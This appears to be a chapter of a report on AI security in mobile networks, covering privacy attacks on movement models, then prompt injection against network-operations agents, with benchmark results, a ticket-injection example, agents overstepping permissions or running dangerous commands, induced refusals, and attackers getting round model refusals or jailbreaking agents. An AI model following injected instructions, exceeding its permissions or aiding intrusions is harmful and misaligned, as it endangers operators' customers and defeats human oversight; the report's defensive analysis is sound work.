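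In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) tested whether movement models memorise the journeys they are trained on. They used three public data sets, two from cell towers in Shanghai and Shenzhen and one of phone GPS positions from a Japanese city. For each three-day journey in the training data, they collected at least 100 unseen journeys by people who moved in a similar way, then ranked the whole group, including the training journey, by the probability the model gave each one. If the model had memorised nothing, about 10% of the training journeys would rank in the top tenth of their group. With a simple neural network for sequences, the share was 21.8% in Shanghai, 67% in Shenzhen and 88.9% in the Japanese city.

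In Shenzhen, the network memorised people with regular routines most strongly. Lower accuracy did not guarantee better protection:

| Model (Shenzhen data) | Correct next-location predictions | Average rank of a training journey (50% would mean no memorisation) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMove, local-attention version | 92.7% | top 28% |
| Simple sequence network | 89.7% | top 10% |
| LSTPM | 86.5% | top 32% |
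| Graph-Flashback | 32.0% | top 5% |

LSTPM memorised the least and the most accurate model memorised the second least, so an operator may be able to reduce memorisation somewhat by choosing a different design.

Kouam and colleagues also simulated two attacks. In one, the attacker knew the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a 72-hour journey and searched for the rest. In the other, the attacker knew the person's home and looked for their workplace. Journeys that the model had memorised more strongly tended to take fewer guesses, although the link varied in strength between data sets. This is evidence that memorisation makes an attack easier, but it doesn't show what share of an operator's subscribers an attacker could trace.

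The experiment probably overstates the risk for a large operator. Each model was trained on only 2,000 journeys, and a model trained on millions would probably depend less on any one of them. Some of the preference may also arise because certain towers appeared more often in the training data, not because the model memorised a person. Kouam and colleagues did not test a defence, but they suggest adding more noise during training for the people a model is most likely to memorise.

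### Leakage from shared updates

In federated learning, each member calculates its update from its own records, so someone who receives or intercepts an update can try to reconstruct those records from it. Unlike in model inversion, the attacker needs access to the training process, usually as the server, rather than to the finished model.

An attacker can recover a record exactly from its gradients when the model is simple and the training step uses only that record. Suppose a model multiplies a phone's map coordinates by two weights and adds a constant. In one training step, the gradient for each weight is the model's error times the corresponding coordinate, and the gradient for the constant is the error. If the phone is at (31, 12) and the error is 0.5, the gradients are 15.5, 6 and 0.5. Dividing the first two by the third gives the phone's location, (31, 12).

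Averaging over several records makes this harder. If a second phone at (10, 40) has an error of 0.3, the average gradients are 9.25, 9 and 0.4, and the same division gives about (23, 22.5), where neither phone has been. *Hear No Evil* (2025) identifies averaging over large batches as a significant limit on such attacks. A malicious server may try to get around this by altering the model it sends out, so the paper proposes that members check the model's parameters for suspicious changes before they train.

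Neural networks don't allow such a simple division, so the attacker guesses a location, calculates the update it would produce and adjusts the guess until that update matches the observed one. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) improved this attack in *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models* by starting from the location recovered in the previous round and asking GPT-3.5 for likely next locations. They tested it on New York bus journeys and location check-ins, with 100 users per data set.

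On the bus data, the average error was 17 in the first round of training, 203 in the twentieth and 959 in the fiftieth. These figures appear to be in metres, since the paper counts an error below 500 metres as a leak. The error grew because updates contain less information as the model converges. The language model made no difference in the first round, but in the fiftieth it reduced the error from 1,563 to 959.

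The server in this experiment received updates calculated from one user's movements, much as it would if phones trained the model. An NWDAF trains on data from a whole region, so its updates should be much harder to reverse. However, *Hierarchical Network Data Analytics Framework for B5G Network Automation* warns that someone who intercepts a trained model sent between NWDAFs could extract characteristics of the training data.

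### Model theft

In model theft by extraction, an attacker collects a model's inputs and outputs and trains a copy to give the same outputs. This differs from an ordinary breach, in which an intruder copies the model file from a server. The extracted copy can save a competitor the cost of development. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that an attacker can study the copy offline, for instance to attempt model inversion, without the original system's access controls and usage limits.

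Gajjar and colleagues trained clones of this kind for their evasion attack. Their copy of the interference detector that uses spectrograms matched the original 99.6% of the time, and their copy of the version that uses performance figures matched 97.7% of the time. For the power-saving rApp, which chooses among six actions, four of five copies matched more than 99% of its decisions on real traffic data from a city. The match depended on the copy's design, and a single-layer copy of the spectrogram detector matched only 62.3% of the time, not much better than guessing between two answers.

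A copy can have a high match rate without sharing the original's weaknesses. A copy with the same design as the spectrogram detector matched it 98.9% of the time, slightly less often than the DenseNet copy did. But in the evasion tests, small changes calculated on the same-design copy did far more damage than those calculated on the DenseNet copy. An attacker who wants to mislead a model therefore benefits from knowing its design.

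Radio signals can reveal part of a model's design when phones train it together. In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) used the messages in which a 5G base station tells phones when to transmit and how much. The network never encrypts these messages. The size of an upload depends on the number of parameters in the model (about 4 megabytes for one million), and the pause between uploads depends on how long the phone takes to train. A receiver without network credentials could use these patterns to tell which of three families of neural network the phones were training. On a laboratory 5G network with three phones, it reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means no missed or false identifications. It did not recover the parameters or the exact design.

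Ericsson recommends limiting the rate of requests and watching for extraction attempts. This helps against an outsider who has to send many queries. In Gajjar and colleagues' attack, a malicious app reads the model's inputs and outputs from the controller's storage, so it sends no queries that could be limited. The better defence against this attack is to deny other apps permission to read the model's outputs unless they need them.

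Katsis and colleagues describe watermarking as a process in which the developer trains a model to give particular answers to secret inputs. The supplier or operator later uses these inputs to confirm that the model is authentic and unmodified. Technically, the watermark is a backdoor planted by the owner. Watermarking is less reliable for detecting theft, because a copy trained only on the model's answers to ordinary inputs may never learn the answers to the secret ones.

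### Authorised users who track people

An application can misuse a model's predictions without attacking the model. An application allowed to ask the NWDAF how many phones will be near a stadium at 20:00 can prepare for congestion. If it can also ask where a particular phone will be then, it can track a person. Both predictions may come from the same movement data, and the second also has legitimate uses, such as reserving computing capacity for that phone.

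Sarikaya and Schott (2025) discuss this risk in *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G*, a now-expired draft for the internet standards body IETF. They note that a network might give outside applications information including users' locations and which phones could take part in federated learning. They describe ways to authorise such access but report no case of misuse.

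Access control can block unauthorized applications. Sarikaya and Schott describe one arrangement in which an application presents a token issued under OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting limited access. The token can restrict the application to certain services, but it can't control what the application's owner does with the answers.

To prevent sharing without consent, the network can store a privacy profile for each subscriber and check it before releasing any of their data. Sarikaya and Schott are also concerned about an earlier step, in which a phone sends its location to the base station without the user's consent. Even if the network checks consent every time, a model retains what it learned from the data of subscribers who withdraw consent after training. A prediction about one person may also reveal the movements of someone who refused consent, such as a spouse who travels with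 them.

A purpose limit restricts data to a stated use, such as predicting congestion. The operator can enforce part of this by providing only totals for an area, but an application can still locate a phone by comparing totals. If it asks how many of 20 chosen phones will be in cell C and gets 12, then removes one phone from the list and gets 11, it knows that the removed phone will be there. A minimum group size of 15 would not prevent this, because the lists contain 20 and 19 phones. Logs can reveal cruder misuse, such as an application asking about the same phone every 10 minutes, or 144 times a day. Once the data has left the network, the operator has to rely on contracts and audits.

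### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change a result, which blocks both the subtraction trick and membership inference. A procedure M, such as training a model or publishing a total, is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε·Pr[M(D') in S] + δ

D and D' are data sets that are identical except that one lacks one subscriber's data, and S is any set of possible results. The inequality has to hold for every such pair, including when D and D' are swapped. M satisfies it by adding random noise.

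Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with a subscriber's data as without it. An attacker who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the subscriber was in the training data can become at most 73% certain. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%. With ε = 10, it is 99.995%, so the guarantee is almost worthless.

δ allows a small chance of failure. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of subscribers. With a million subscribers and a δ of 0.001, a procedure could publish about 1,000 people's complete records and still satisfy the definition.

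An operator also has to check what the guarantee covers. If D and D' differ by one measurement report, an ε of 0.1 applies to each report, and the protection for a subscriber with 100 reports in the data can weaken to an ε of up to 10. Even a strong guarantee doesn't prevent inferences from general patterns, such as guessing that someone in the factory town works at the factory.

#### The cost in accuracy

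Suppose an operator publishes the number of phones in each cell once. One person changes a single total by at most one, so with ε = 1 the standard method adds noise with an average size of one phone. If the operator publishes hourly totals for a day, one person can affect 24 of them, and the average size of the noise has to rise to 24 phones to keep the same ε for the whole day. That is an error of 0.6% for a city-centre cell with 4,000 phones, but 60% for a village cell with 40, which makes the village total useless for planning.

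To train a neural network this way, engineers use a method called DP-SGD, which clips each contribution to a maximum size and adds noise. Zheng and colleagues tested it against their attack on federated learning:

| ε | Attacker's average error (New York bus data) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,960 |
| 5 | 1,916 |
| 10 | 1,523 |
| 20 | 840 |
| 50 | 251 |

At ε = 50, the average error is below 500 metres, which Zheng and colleagues count as a leak. At ε = 20, the error is above 500 metres, but the formal guarantee is practically meaningless because it allows a result to be 485 million times as likely with a person's data as without it. A large ε can therefore defeat a known attack without providing any meaningful guarantee against a better one.

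The model's accuracy fell as Zheng and colleagues added noise. They also propose a defence that adds more noise in riskier rounds. In their results, this defence resists the attack less well than DP-SGD at the same ε, although they claim it resists better. At ε = 1, the attacker's error was 1,586 with the new defence, less than a third of the error with DP-SGD. The new defence may still keep more accuracy for a given risk of leaks, as they also claim.

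In *Differential Privacy*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025) also found that DP-SGD greatly reduced leakage from updates, with a moderate loss of usefulness in the model. A variant that replaces the noise with a penalty during training kept the model accurate but did not stop reconstruction. They did not use mobility data, so the loss could differ for an operator's model.

### Secure aggregation

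Secure aggregation lets a server add up members' updates without seeing any individual update. Each pair of members agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates.

Suppose three NWDAFs have updates of 0.1, 0.1 and −1.9. The first and second share the number 7, the first and third share 4, and the second and third share 2. The first sends 0.1 + 7 + 4 = 11.1, the second sends 0.1 − 7 + 2 = −4.9, and the third sends −1.9 − 4 − 2 = −7.9. The server adds these to get the correct total of −1.7 but can't work out any single update. Real systems use very large random numbers and need a way to recover if an NWDAF disconnects, because the random numbers it shared would no longer cancel.

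Secure aggregation also hides a poisoner's update from the server. In the earlier example of ten NWDAFs, nine sent +0.1 and the attacker sent −1.9, and taking the median removed the attacker's influence. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total, −1.0, the same total ten honest members would produce by sending −0.1 each. The server therefore can't take a median, look for outliers or keep a record of each member's behaviour.

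One compromise is for members to attach a cryptographic proof that their update is below a maximum size, which restores the protection of clipping but requires more computation. Another is for the server to aggregate in small groups. If it pairs up the ten NWDAFs, four pairs average +0.1 and the attacker's pair averages −0.9, so the median of the pair averages is still +0.1. However, an average of two updates hides the individual updates much less than an average of ten does.

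Whether secure aggregation is worth losing the ability to inspect individual updates depends mainly on who runs the server. An operator that owns the server and every NWDAF already holds the raw data, so it probably gains more from inspecting updates than from hiding them. The case for secure aggregation is stronger when phones or other companies take part, which 3GPP has studied. The finished model can still memorise data about individuals, so secure aggregation can't replace differential privacy.

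### Delivering models to phones

Once an operator sends a model to phones, it also has to protect the model on the way. ETSI describes three methods:

| | Control plane | User plane | Mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Signalling security between the phone and the core network, against eavesdropping, tampering and replay | Application security, which can run end to end between the model's provider and the phone | Keys arranged over the control plane protect a model sent over the user plane |
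| Capacity | Low, because large models can disrupt signalling | High | High |
| Operator control | Full | Little, because the operator can't inspect the model | Shared by the home operator, the serving operator and the model's owner |

When the core network sends a model to a phone over the control plane, it protects the model with a key derived from the security it has already set up with the phone. The phone verifies the model and confirms receipt. A model with five million parameters of 4 bytes each takes up about 20 megabytes, so sending it to a million phones moves about 20 terabytes through channels designed for short messages.

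ETSI notes that the user plane doesn't fully support the different arrangements for owning and managing a model. The hybrid approach is meant to solve this. For example, when a phone is roaming, its home operator, the local operator and the company that built the model can all have some control over the keys, while the model travels as ordinary data. This is probably the best choice for large models that affect the network, such as one that optimises handovers, although it requires more coordination than the other two approaches.

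All three methods protect the model from outsiders during delivery, but not necessarily from the phone's owner. ETSI's procedures allow a phone to use the model only under set conditions, but the phone has to decrypt the model to run it. Unless the phone has secure hardware that protects the decrypted model from extraction, an attacker can buy a phone, extract the parameters and attack the model with full knowledge of how it works. An operator that can't accept this risk can keep the model in the network and send phones only its predictions.

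## Language-model agents in network operations

Most of the models described so far take numbers as input, so an attacker who wants a wrong answer has to find numbers that produce one. A language model takes text, so an attacker can write instructions to the model in that text. The harm depends on what the operator has connected to the model's output.

### Predicting, recommending and acting

The same language model can predict, recommend or act as an agent, depending on which tools the operator gives it. For example, it might estimate an 80% chance that a cell will be overloaded at 18:00, or suggest moving some users to a neighbouring cell, which an engineer would accept or reject. As an agent, it would move the users itself. ETSI defines AI agents as software that combines AI models with interfaces to other software, hardware, people or agents to complete tasks for a user.

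The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes increasing levels of autonomy for language-model agents. At the lowest level, the software only retrieves and summarises information. At higher levels it suggests what to investigate, then drafts configuration changes and runs checks on them. At the highest level it applies changes and continuously verifies the results. An operator can permit the software to draft changes without permitting it to apply them.

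### What operators use language models for

When equipment fails, a language model can search the text logs, group similar failures and suggest a cause. It can then write what ETSI calls a course of action, which may include instructions for engineers, configuration changes and software patches. It can do this using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. If the course of action contains only configuration and code changes, other software can apply it without an engineer, so the network can repair itself to a limited extent. Language models can also draft the configuration files for new equipment.

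Besides routing trouble tickets, a model can decide whether a problem needs a more senior team. After engineers close the ticket, the model can summarise the fix and publish it as a recommended procedure for similar cases.

Some designs only recommend actions. *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (2026) describes an rApp that reads logs and configuration through restricted tools and needs explicit human approval before anything changes.

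### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker addresses the model, for example by telling a customer-service chatbot to ignore its rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the instructions in a ticket, log or document that the model reads later while working for someone else.

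Injection is possible because the model receives the operator's instructions and the data as one stream of text. It gives the model a different task, whereas evasion makes a model misjudge its input. Unlike poisoning, injection leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

An attacker may need only a phone to deliver malicious text to an agent. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) points out that an agent may read system logs, data from several suppliers' interfaces and descriptive data about phones, while conventional models take a fixed set of numbers. It also warns that a prompt injection at the edge of the network could spread if agents in the radio, transport and core networks share context through a common protocol.

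### A ticket that contains a command

Suppose a business customer reports slow data at a warehouse, and the operator asks an agent to find the cause. The ticket describes the problem accurately but falsely adds that the operator's engineers have approved switching off the traffic filter on the router that serves the site.

The agent's software copies a ticket containing a sentence about switching off a filter into the model's input, below the operator's instructions and next to some logs. The model treats that sentence as part of its task and produces a request to switch off the filter. The request alone changes nothing in the network. The configuration tool then checks whether the agent's account has permission to make the change and, if so, switches off the filter.

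If the agent's account can only sort tickets, the worst result is a ticket in the wrong queue. If it can read subscriber records and reply to customers, an attacker could use a ticket to request another subscriber's data. If it can configure routers, an attack could expose all of them, whether the account covers one router at one site or 2,000 routers. Security engineers call the agent a "confused deputy" because an attacker who has no access to a router gets the agent, which does, to misuse it.

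ETSI considers models that read customers' tickets to be at high risk of prompt injection. It also warns of leaked private data and of false answers, which can create a legal problem because some jurisdictions treat a model's reply to a customer like official documentation. It recommends cleaning the input and using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) for material such as frequently asked questions. However, if retrieval also draws on procedures that a model has written from closed tickets, an injected instruction could survive in a procedure and reach agents working on other customers' faults.

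### Instructions in logs and weaknesses in repairs

Logs can carry injections too. ETSI warns that they may contain malicious code or instructions that other systems then execute. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) explains that an attacker may not need a login to write to a log, because an application that rejects a user's input often records it in the error message.

ETSI's other example is a repair that fixes the fault but introduces a vulnerability. For instance, a monitoring system loses contact with a base station, and a model writes a script that restores the connection by accepting traffic from any address instead of only the monitoring system's. The alarm clears, so the repair appears to have worked. According to ETSI, even unaltered public models can write vulnerable code, and poisoned training data can make this more likely. ETSI recommends running the code in an isolated environment and detecting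 malicious prompts. Detecting malicious prompts doesn't help when the model writes vulnerable code in response to a harmless one.

### Experiments with injected text

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on network operations. Each test gave a model a legitimate task, a piece of operational text such as a ticket or log, and simulated tools for actions ranging from fetching logs to changing a configuration. The model then chose one action. Forty of the texts contained blunt commands, such as an order to ignore policy, and another 40 contained plausible claims, such as a manager's approval or an emergency. Testing three small open models on these 80 texts gave 240 attacks.

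Without a defence, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacks. The blunt commands succeeded 67.5% of the time and the plausible claims 97.5%. Shayoni and colleagues then compared several defences, and tested some of them on legitimate changes that the operator had approved:

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions before the text | 25.6% | 100% |
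| The same, with a reminder after the text | 21.7% | Not tested |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second model call that checks the action without seeing the text | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Block on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0% |
| Check against the operator's change records | 0% | 100% |

In the last defence, a program outside the model allows a proposed change only if the operator's records show an approval for that tool, device and modification, and the approved time window is open. In the warehouse example, the approval mentioned in the ticket is not in the records, so the filter stays on. The block on all configuration changes still failed in 5% of attacks because the attacker in those cases asked for a map of the internal network, which an agent can reveal without changing anything.

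The defences that rely on the model varied greatly between models. With markers around the text, Qwen2.5-7B still chose an unsafe action in 48.8% of attacks, compared with 1.3% for Llama3.1-8B.

The 0% for the record check follows largely from the test's assumptions. None of the attacks had a matching approval, and the attacker could not alter the records. The check also did not make the models themselves more resistant to the attacks. When it blocked an action, it substituted a harmless one such as fetching logs, which the benchmark usually counted as useful. Its reported usefulness of 99.2% is the sum of the 16.7% of attacks in which undefended models chose a useful action and the further 82.5% in which the check intervened. An operator's network would be safe, but its agent would have made little progress on most of those tickets.

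An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it a command. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested agents that repair ordinary web applications. With only public access, the attacker got a false explanation of a fault and a harmful "repair" into the monitoring data. Across 180 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents proposed or carried out the attacker's repair about 90% of the time. Standard injected commands failed in every trial, even in the setup easiest to attack, and the agents identified just over half of them as malicious.

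This attack resembles a false measurement report more than a classic injection, which probably explains why it got past three existing injection detectors. Pasquini and colleagues' defence removes user-supplied text from the monitoring data before the agent reads it. It blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work. This approach suits logs, because engineers rarely need a user's exact words to find a fault, but it would not suit trouble tickets, where the customer's words are often the main evidence.

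Shah tested eight larger models on cloud-computing logs. The share of trials in which a model ran the attacker's exact command ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. When Shah told the models to report their findings without making repairs, the rate fell to 30% for Llama and was below 2% for the other seven. Microsoft's injection detector caught one of the 32 malicious texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts when they appeared outside a log.

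Better models considerably reduce the risk of prompt injection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the strongest attack succeeded in about 5% of attempts against GPT-5, far less often than against open models. But if each attempt has an independent 5% chance, an attacker who files 20 malicious tickets has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

None of these experiments used a live mobile network, and the models were smaller or older than the best ones now available, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to what an operator's agent would do today. The comparison between defences is more useful, because a check on an action works the same way whichever model proposed it.

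### Errors and overreach without an attacker

Agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. In Shah's trials with harmless logs, Llama 3.3 70B ran a dangerous command 44% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 18% of the time. Some of these logs described repairs that engineers had already completed, to test whether an agent would repeat them. Claude Opus 4.6 ran the attacker's command in only 8.8% of the attacks.

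In *MobiLLM*, Wen, Sharma and colleagues (2025) built a system of agents that respond to attacks on an O-RAN network. They tested it on ten recorded incidents, five times each, but did not attack the agents themselves. The system included the correct attack technique in its top three suggestions 94% of the time, but called the correct tool only 64% of the time.

In one incident that the system failed to handle, an attacker altered a message to make a phone reveal its permanent identity before the phone and the network had set up security. The system proposed integrity protection, a plausible response because it detects altered messages, but this protection starts only after authentication, too late to stop the attack. Wen and colleagues attribute the error to the general-purpose model's limited knowledge of 3GPP procedures.

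Sometimes an agent causes harm by repeating an action that would be acceptable on its own. *AgentxGCore* (2026), which tests agents in a mobile core, warns that an agent with full control could repeatedly switch network functions on and off, interrupting users' sessions. A limit of, say, one restart per function per hour would contain the harm without anyone having to work out why the agent kept restarting functions.

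An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the operator has allowed, even if it is pursuing the task it was given. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after the portal denied its initial request.

An agent that switches off a filter does the same damage whether it followed an injected instruction or misread a log, so controls on actions limit the harm from both attacks and mistakes. In Shayoni and colleagues' harmless scenarios, the undefended agents took an unsafe action in 2 of 120 cases, and the check against change records prevented both. A detector that looks for malicious text would have missed them because these scenarios contained none.

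### Controls and their limits

Narrow permissions limit the damage most directly, because an agent can't switch off a filter if its account has no right to do so. *6G* (2026) proposes that future networks write each agent's permitted scope into its digital certificate. But an agent that makes repairs needs some power to make changes to the network, and permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. For example, it is reasonable to let a support agent read subscriber records and answer customers, but an agent with both permissions could leak the records in its answers.

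To separate data from instructions, an operator can mark tickets and logs as untrusted and tell the model not to follow any instructions in them. The model may still follow them, as it did in 18.3% of the attacks on marked text. Markers also don't help the model recognise a false explanation of a fault, because the model is supposed to use the text as evidence.

A test network lets the operator try a change before customers depend on it. The *6G* proposal would test high-impact changes on a digital twin, a software copy of the network, and use quicker checks for routine decisions. For control loops that are too fast for either, it would set limits in advance. However, a copy may differ from the real network. The order of steps can also matter as much as the result. If an agent moves traffic from one link to another but shuts the first before the second is ready, customers lose service in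 between, even though the final configuration is correct. Bilal and colleagues recommend trying a change on a small part of the network first and preparing a way to undo it. Even then, a test that measures only whether service works would pass the script that accepts connections from any address.

Human approval is most valuable for changes that could affect many customers or are hard to reverse. If an operator requires it for every change, reviewers may stop paying attention. If an agent makes 200 requests in an eight-hour shift and each takes two minutes to review properly, the reviews take 6 hours and 40 minutes. The requests can also be misleading. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, agents made the attacker's false explanation more convincing by adding true details, such as the exact version of the server software. Bilal and colleagues found no study devoted to how well people supervise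 operational agents over long periods, so it is uncertain how much protection approval gives in practice.

Records of every action an agent takes help engineers undo damage and find its cause. According to Bilal and colleagues, a record should include the evidence the agent retrieved, each tool it called, the settings it used, the proposed and actual changes, and the checks that allowed them. Each entry can contain a digital fingerprint of the previous one so that engineers can detect later tampering. Records don't prevent the first harmful action, and even a complete list of actions may not show why the agent took them.

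An attacker can also exploit an agent's caution. Bilal and colleagues describe documents planted to make an agent repeatedly refuse its work, which delays the response to a real incident. Tighter permissions don't help, because the harm comes from inaction. The operator needs another way to handle the incident, such as passing it to an engineer after the second refusal.

### Agents that act for customers

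Some agents that reach an operator's systems belong to outsiders. AT&T told Reuters that it is working to verify whether outside agents that ask for access to customer accounts are acting for legitimate customers. It also uses encryption, multi-factor authentication and human oversight of data access. AT&T's technology chief, Jeremy Legg, said the whole industry faces risks from outside software and agents, and that the company can't solve the problem alone.

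When an agent acts for a customer, the operator has to establish who runs it, which customer it represents and what that customer has authorised. Suppose a customer asks an assistant to look for a cheaper plan, and the assistant logs in and requests a replacement SIM. Whoever gets the new SIM can receive the customer's calls and text messages, including security codes. A correct password doesn't show that the customer authorised the replacement. A token that expires after an hour and only allows the assistant to read the bill would block the request.

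Verifying identity can't rule out prompt injection, because a genuine customer's assistant may have read a malicious web page before contacting the operator. *6G Needs Agents* (2026) therefore calls for telecom-specific tests of agents' resistance to prompt injection, as well as strong identity checks and protected communication between agents. TM Forum (2026) has started an industry project on securing interactions between agents.

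### Proving what an agent did

TM Forum now validates the levels operators reach on its autonomy scale. Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress* reports that TDC NET of Denmark has been verified at Level 4. But Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV: "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted."

Lupo wants operators to be able to show where a model came from, what data trained it and what instructions it received, as well as which agent made a change and whether it had permission. Lupo argues that logs may not be enough, because an operator has to reconstruct the decision as well as the event.

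In October 2026 TM Forum announced a certification for AI governance, developed with the consulting firm Accenture and supported by ten founding operators. Applicants submit evidence about policy, people, processes and technical controls. At a TM Forum hackathon the same month, 40 teams built and tested controls for agents in a simulated telecom network. The winning team's system stopped operations that exceeded set limits and passed the decision to a person. This shows that such a stop is feasible, but not how often it would interrupt useful work.

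A survey by TM Forum and IBM found that 72% of communications providers considered their AI trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for this. Developing Telecoms (2026) reports similar figures from TM Forum's chief executive, 72% and 18%, but says they describe enterprises and their AI agents, so the two reports may refer to different questions. TM Forum has an interest in these findings because it offers the certification meant to close the gap between trust and evidence.

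Telenor focuses more on preparation. Its business security officer, Terje Jensen, told TelecomTV that the Norwegian company is testing what the most advanced models can do and using them to look for flaws in its own software. It also asks suppliers to report vulnerabilities before a patch is ready, so it can take other precautions, and is checking whether its recovery plans cover the new kinds of crisis that such models could cause. These measures would help after an agent's mistake or an attack, but they don't provide the record of decisions that Lupo asks for.

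### How much autonomy to allow

The main argument for giving agents more autonomy is speed. If a fault leaves 5,000 customers without service, a ten-minute wait for approval adds 50,000 customer-minutes to the outage. Agents can also combine logs, tickets and measurements that engineers would otherwise have to search separately. According to Developing Telecoms, Level 4 networks, in which AI makes the decisions in specific situations, already exist.

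Even supporters of agents see security as a serious obstacle. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* argues for putting agents in charge, but concludes that they will remain too vulnerable for real deployment without provable limits on what they can do. Kheirkhah (2026) likewise says in a GSMA presentation, *Shaping the Future of Connectivity*, that existing agent frameworks are not yet ready for telecom operations, and notes that plans for the 6G core include a mandatory operator control over AI-driven actions.

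The evidence also supports caution about the most powerful agents. Of the 28 studies of language models that Bilal and colleagues audited directly, 13 covered operational systems, and none demonstrated broad closed-loop control. The evidence was much stronger for agents that read data and diagnose faults than for agents that change configurations.

An operator can set an agent's autonomy separately for each action. An agent could read logs freely and adjust one antenna within fixed limits, since the operator can quickly reverse the adjustment. A routing change across a whole region would need a matching change record, a staged rollout and an engineer's approval, because a mistake could also cut off the engineers who have to repair it.

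## Attacks on operators carried out with AI

Attackers can run agents too. AI is an attack tool when a model does part of the work of breaking into a system, stealing data or disrupting a service. The target in the cases below was usually an ordinary server rather than a model, so an operator that uses no machine learning faces these attacks as well.

### Faster work and new abilities

A skilled person could already do much of what attackers now use AI models for, only more slowly. According to The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks*, a Chinese group known as Teleboyi used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. Ordinary scripts have done such scanning for decades. A model can also write a fluent, well-informed phishing message to a network engineer in any language, but criminals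 wrote convincing messages before these models existed.

AI mostly helps attackers carry out more attacks. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm cited in the same article, found that state-affiliated Chinese groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI. The figure counts attacks whether or not they succeeded, and the groups may have had other reasons to become more active.

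*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a ransomware attack the team investigated. AI agents got through a company's defences layer by layer, using more than 50 known techniques. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks for the same work. The attacker described the AI tools during ransom negotiations, and had a reason to exaggerate their abilities. If an agent did in one day what takes a person two weeks, the same person could attempt 14 intrusions in the time of one, so smaller targets such as an operator's small suppliers would become worth attacking.

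Finding unknown software flaws is harder to classify as either faster work or a new ability. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had never found a flaw in the Linux operating system before 2026. He then found many with one of Anthropic's models, and he now considers such models better at this work than he is, according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*. His employer sells the models, but he was known as a sceptic about AI hacking. People have always found flaws in Linux, so for the profession as a whole AI makes existing work faster, but it gives a new ability to an attacker who could never have found a flaw alone.

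The clearest new ability AI gives attackers is adapting after a failure without human help. A conventional attack script stops, or blindly continues, when one of its steps fails. An agent can read the error message and try something else, so its owner can leave an intrusion running overnight or run several at once. Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* quotes Anthropic's November 2025 account of a campaign against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, which Anthropic believed to be the first documented large-scale attack without substantial human intervention. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found the same way of working among every class of attacker the company had investigated. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated intrusion as a sign of a well-funded group, often a state, but Anthropic no longer considers that sign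 reliable.

In a campaign that Unit 42 described in July 2026, an attacker's AI agent met a well-configured target, searched for other flaws by itself and moved on to more promising software. All three of its autonomous attempts failed because the targets required a login or had automatic login switched off, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. These are ordinary settings that an administrator can check in minutes. The attacker did better by hand, taking data through one flaw and running commands through another, but did not gain full control of any target.

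Operators can't count on the models to refuse attackers' requests. Cisco Talos, the network equipment maker's threat research group, found that attackers seldom needed elaborate tricks because claiming to have permission usually worked. When a model did refuse, one attacker switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

### Operation Snowball

The most detailed public case of an attack on a telecom company carried out with AI is a campaign that Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malicious software, calls Operation Snowball. Malbear published its reconstruction on 8 November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, Malbear came across the attacker's working folder while searching the internet for unprotected directories. The folder held more than 70 transcripts of an AI agent's sessions, along with reports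 the agent had written. These covered more than two weeks of attacks on a European telecommunications provider, which Malbear has not named, and on 13 organisations that used the provider's data centre and cloud.

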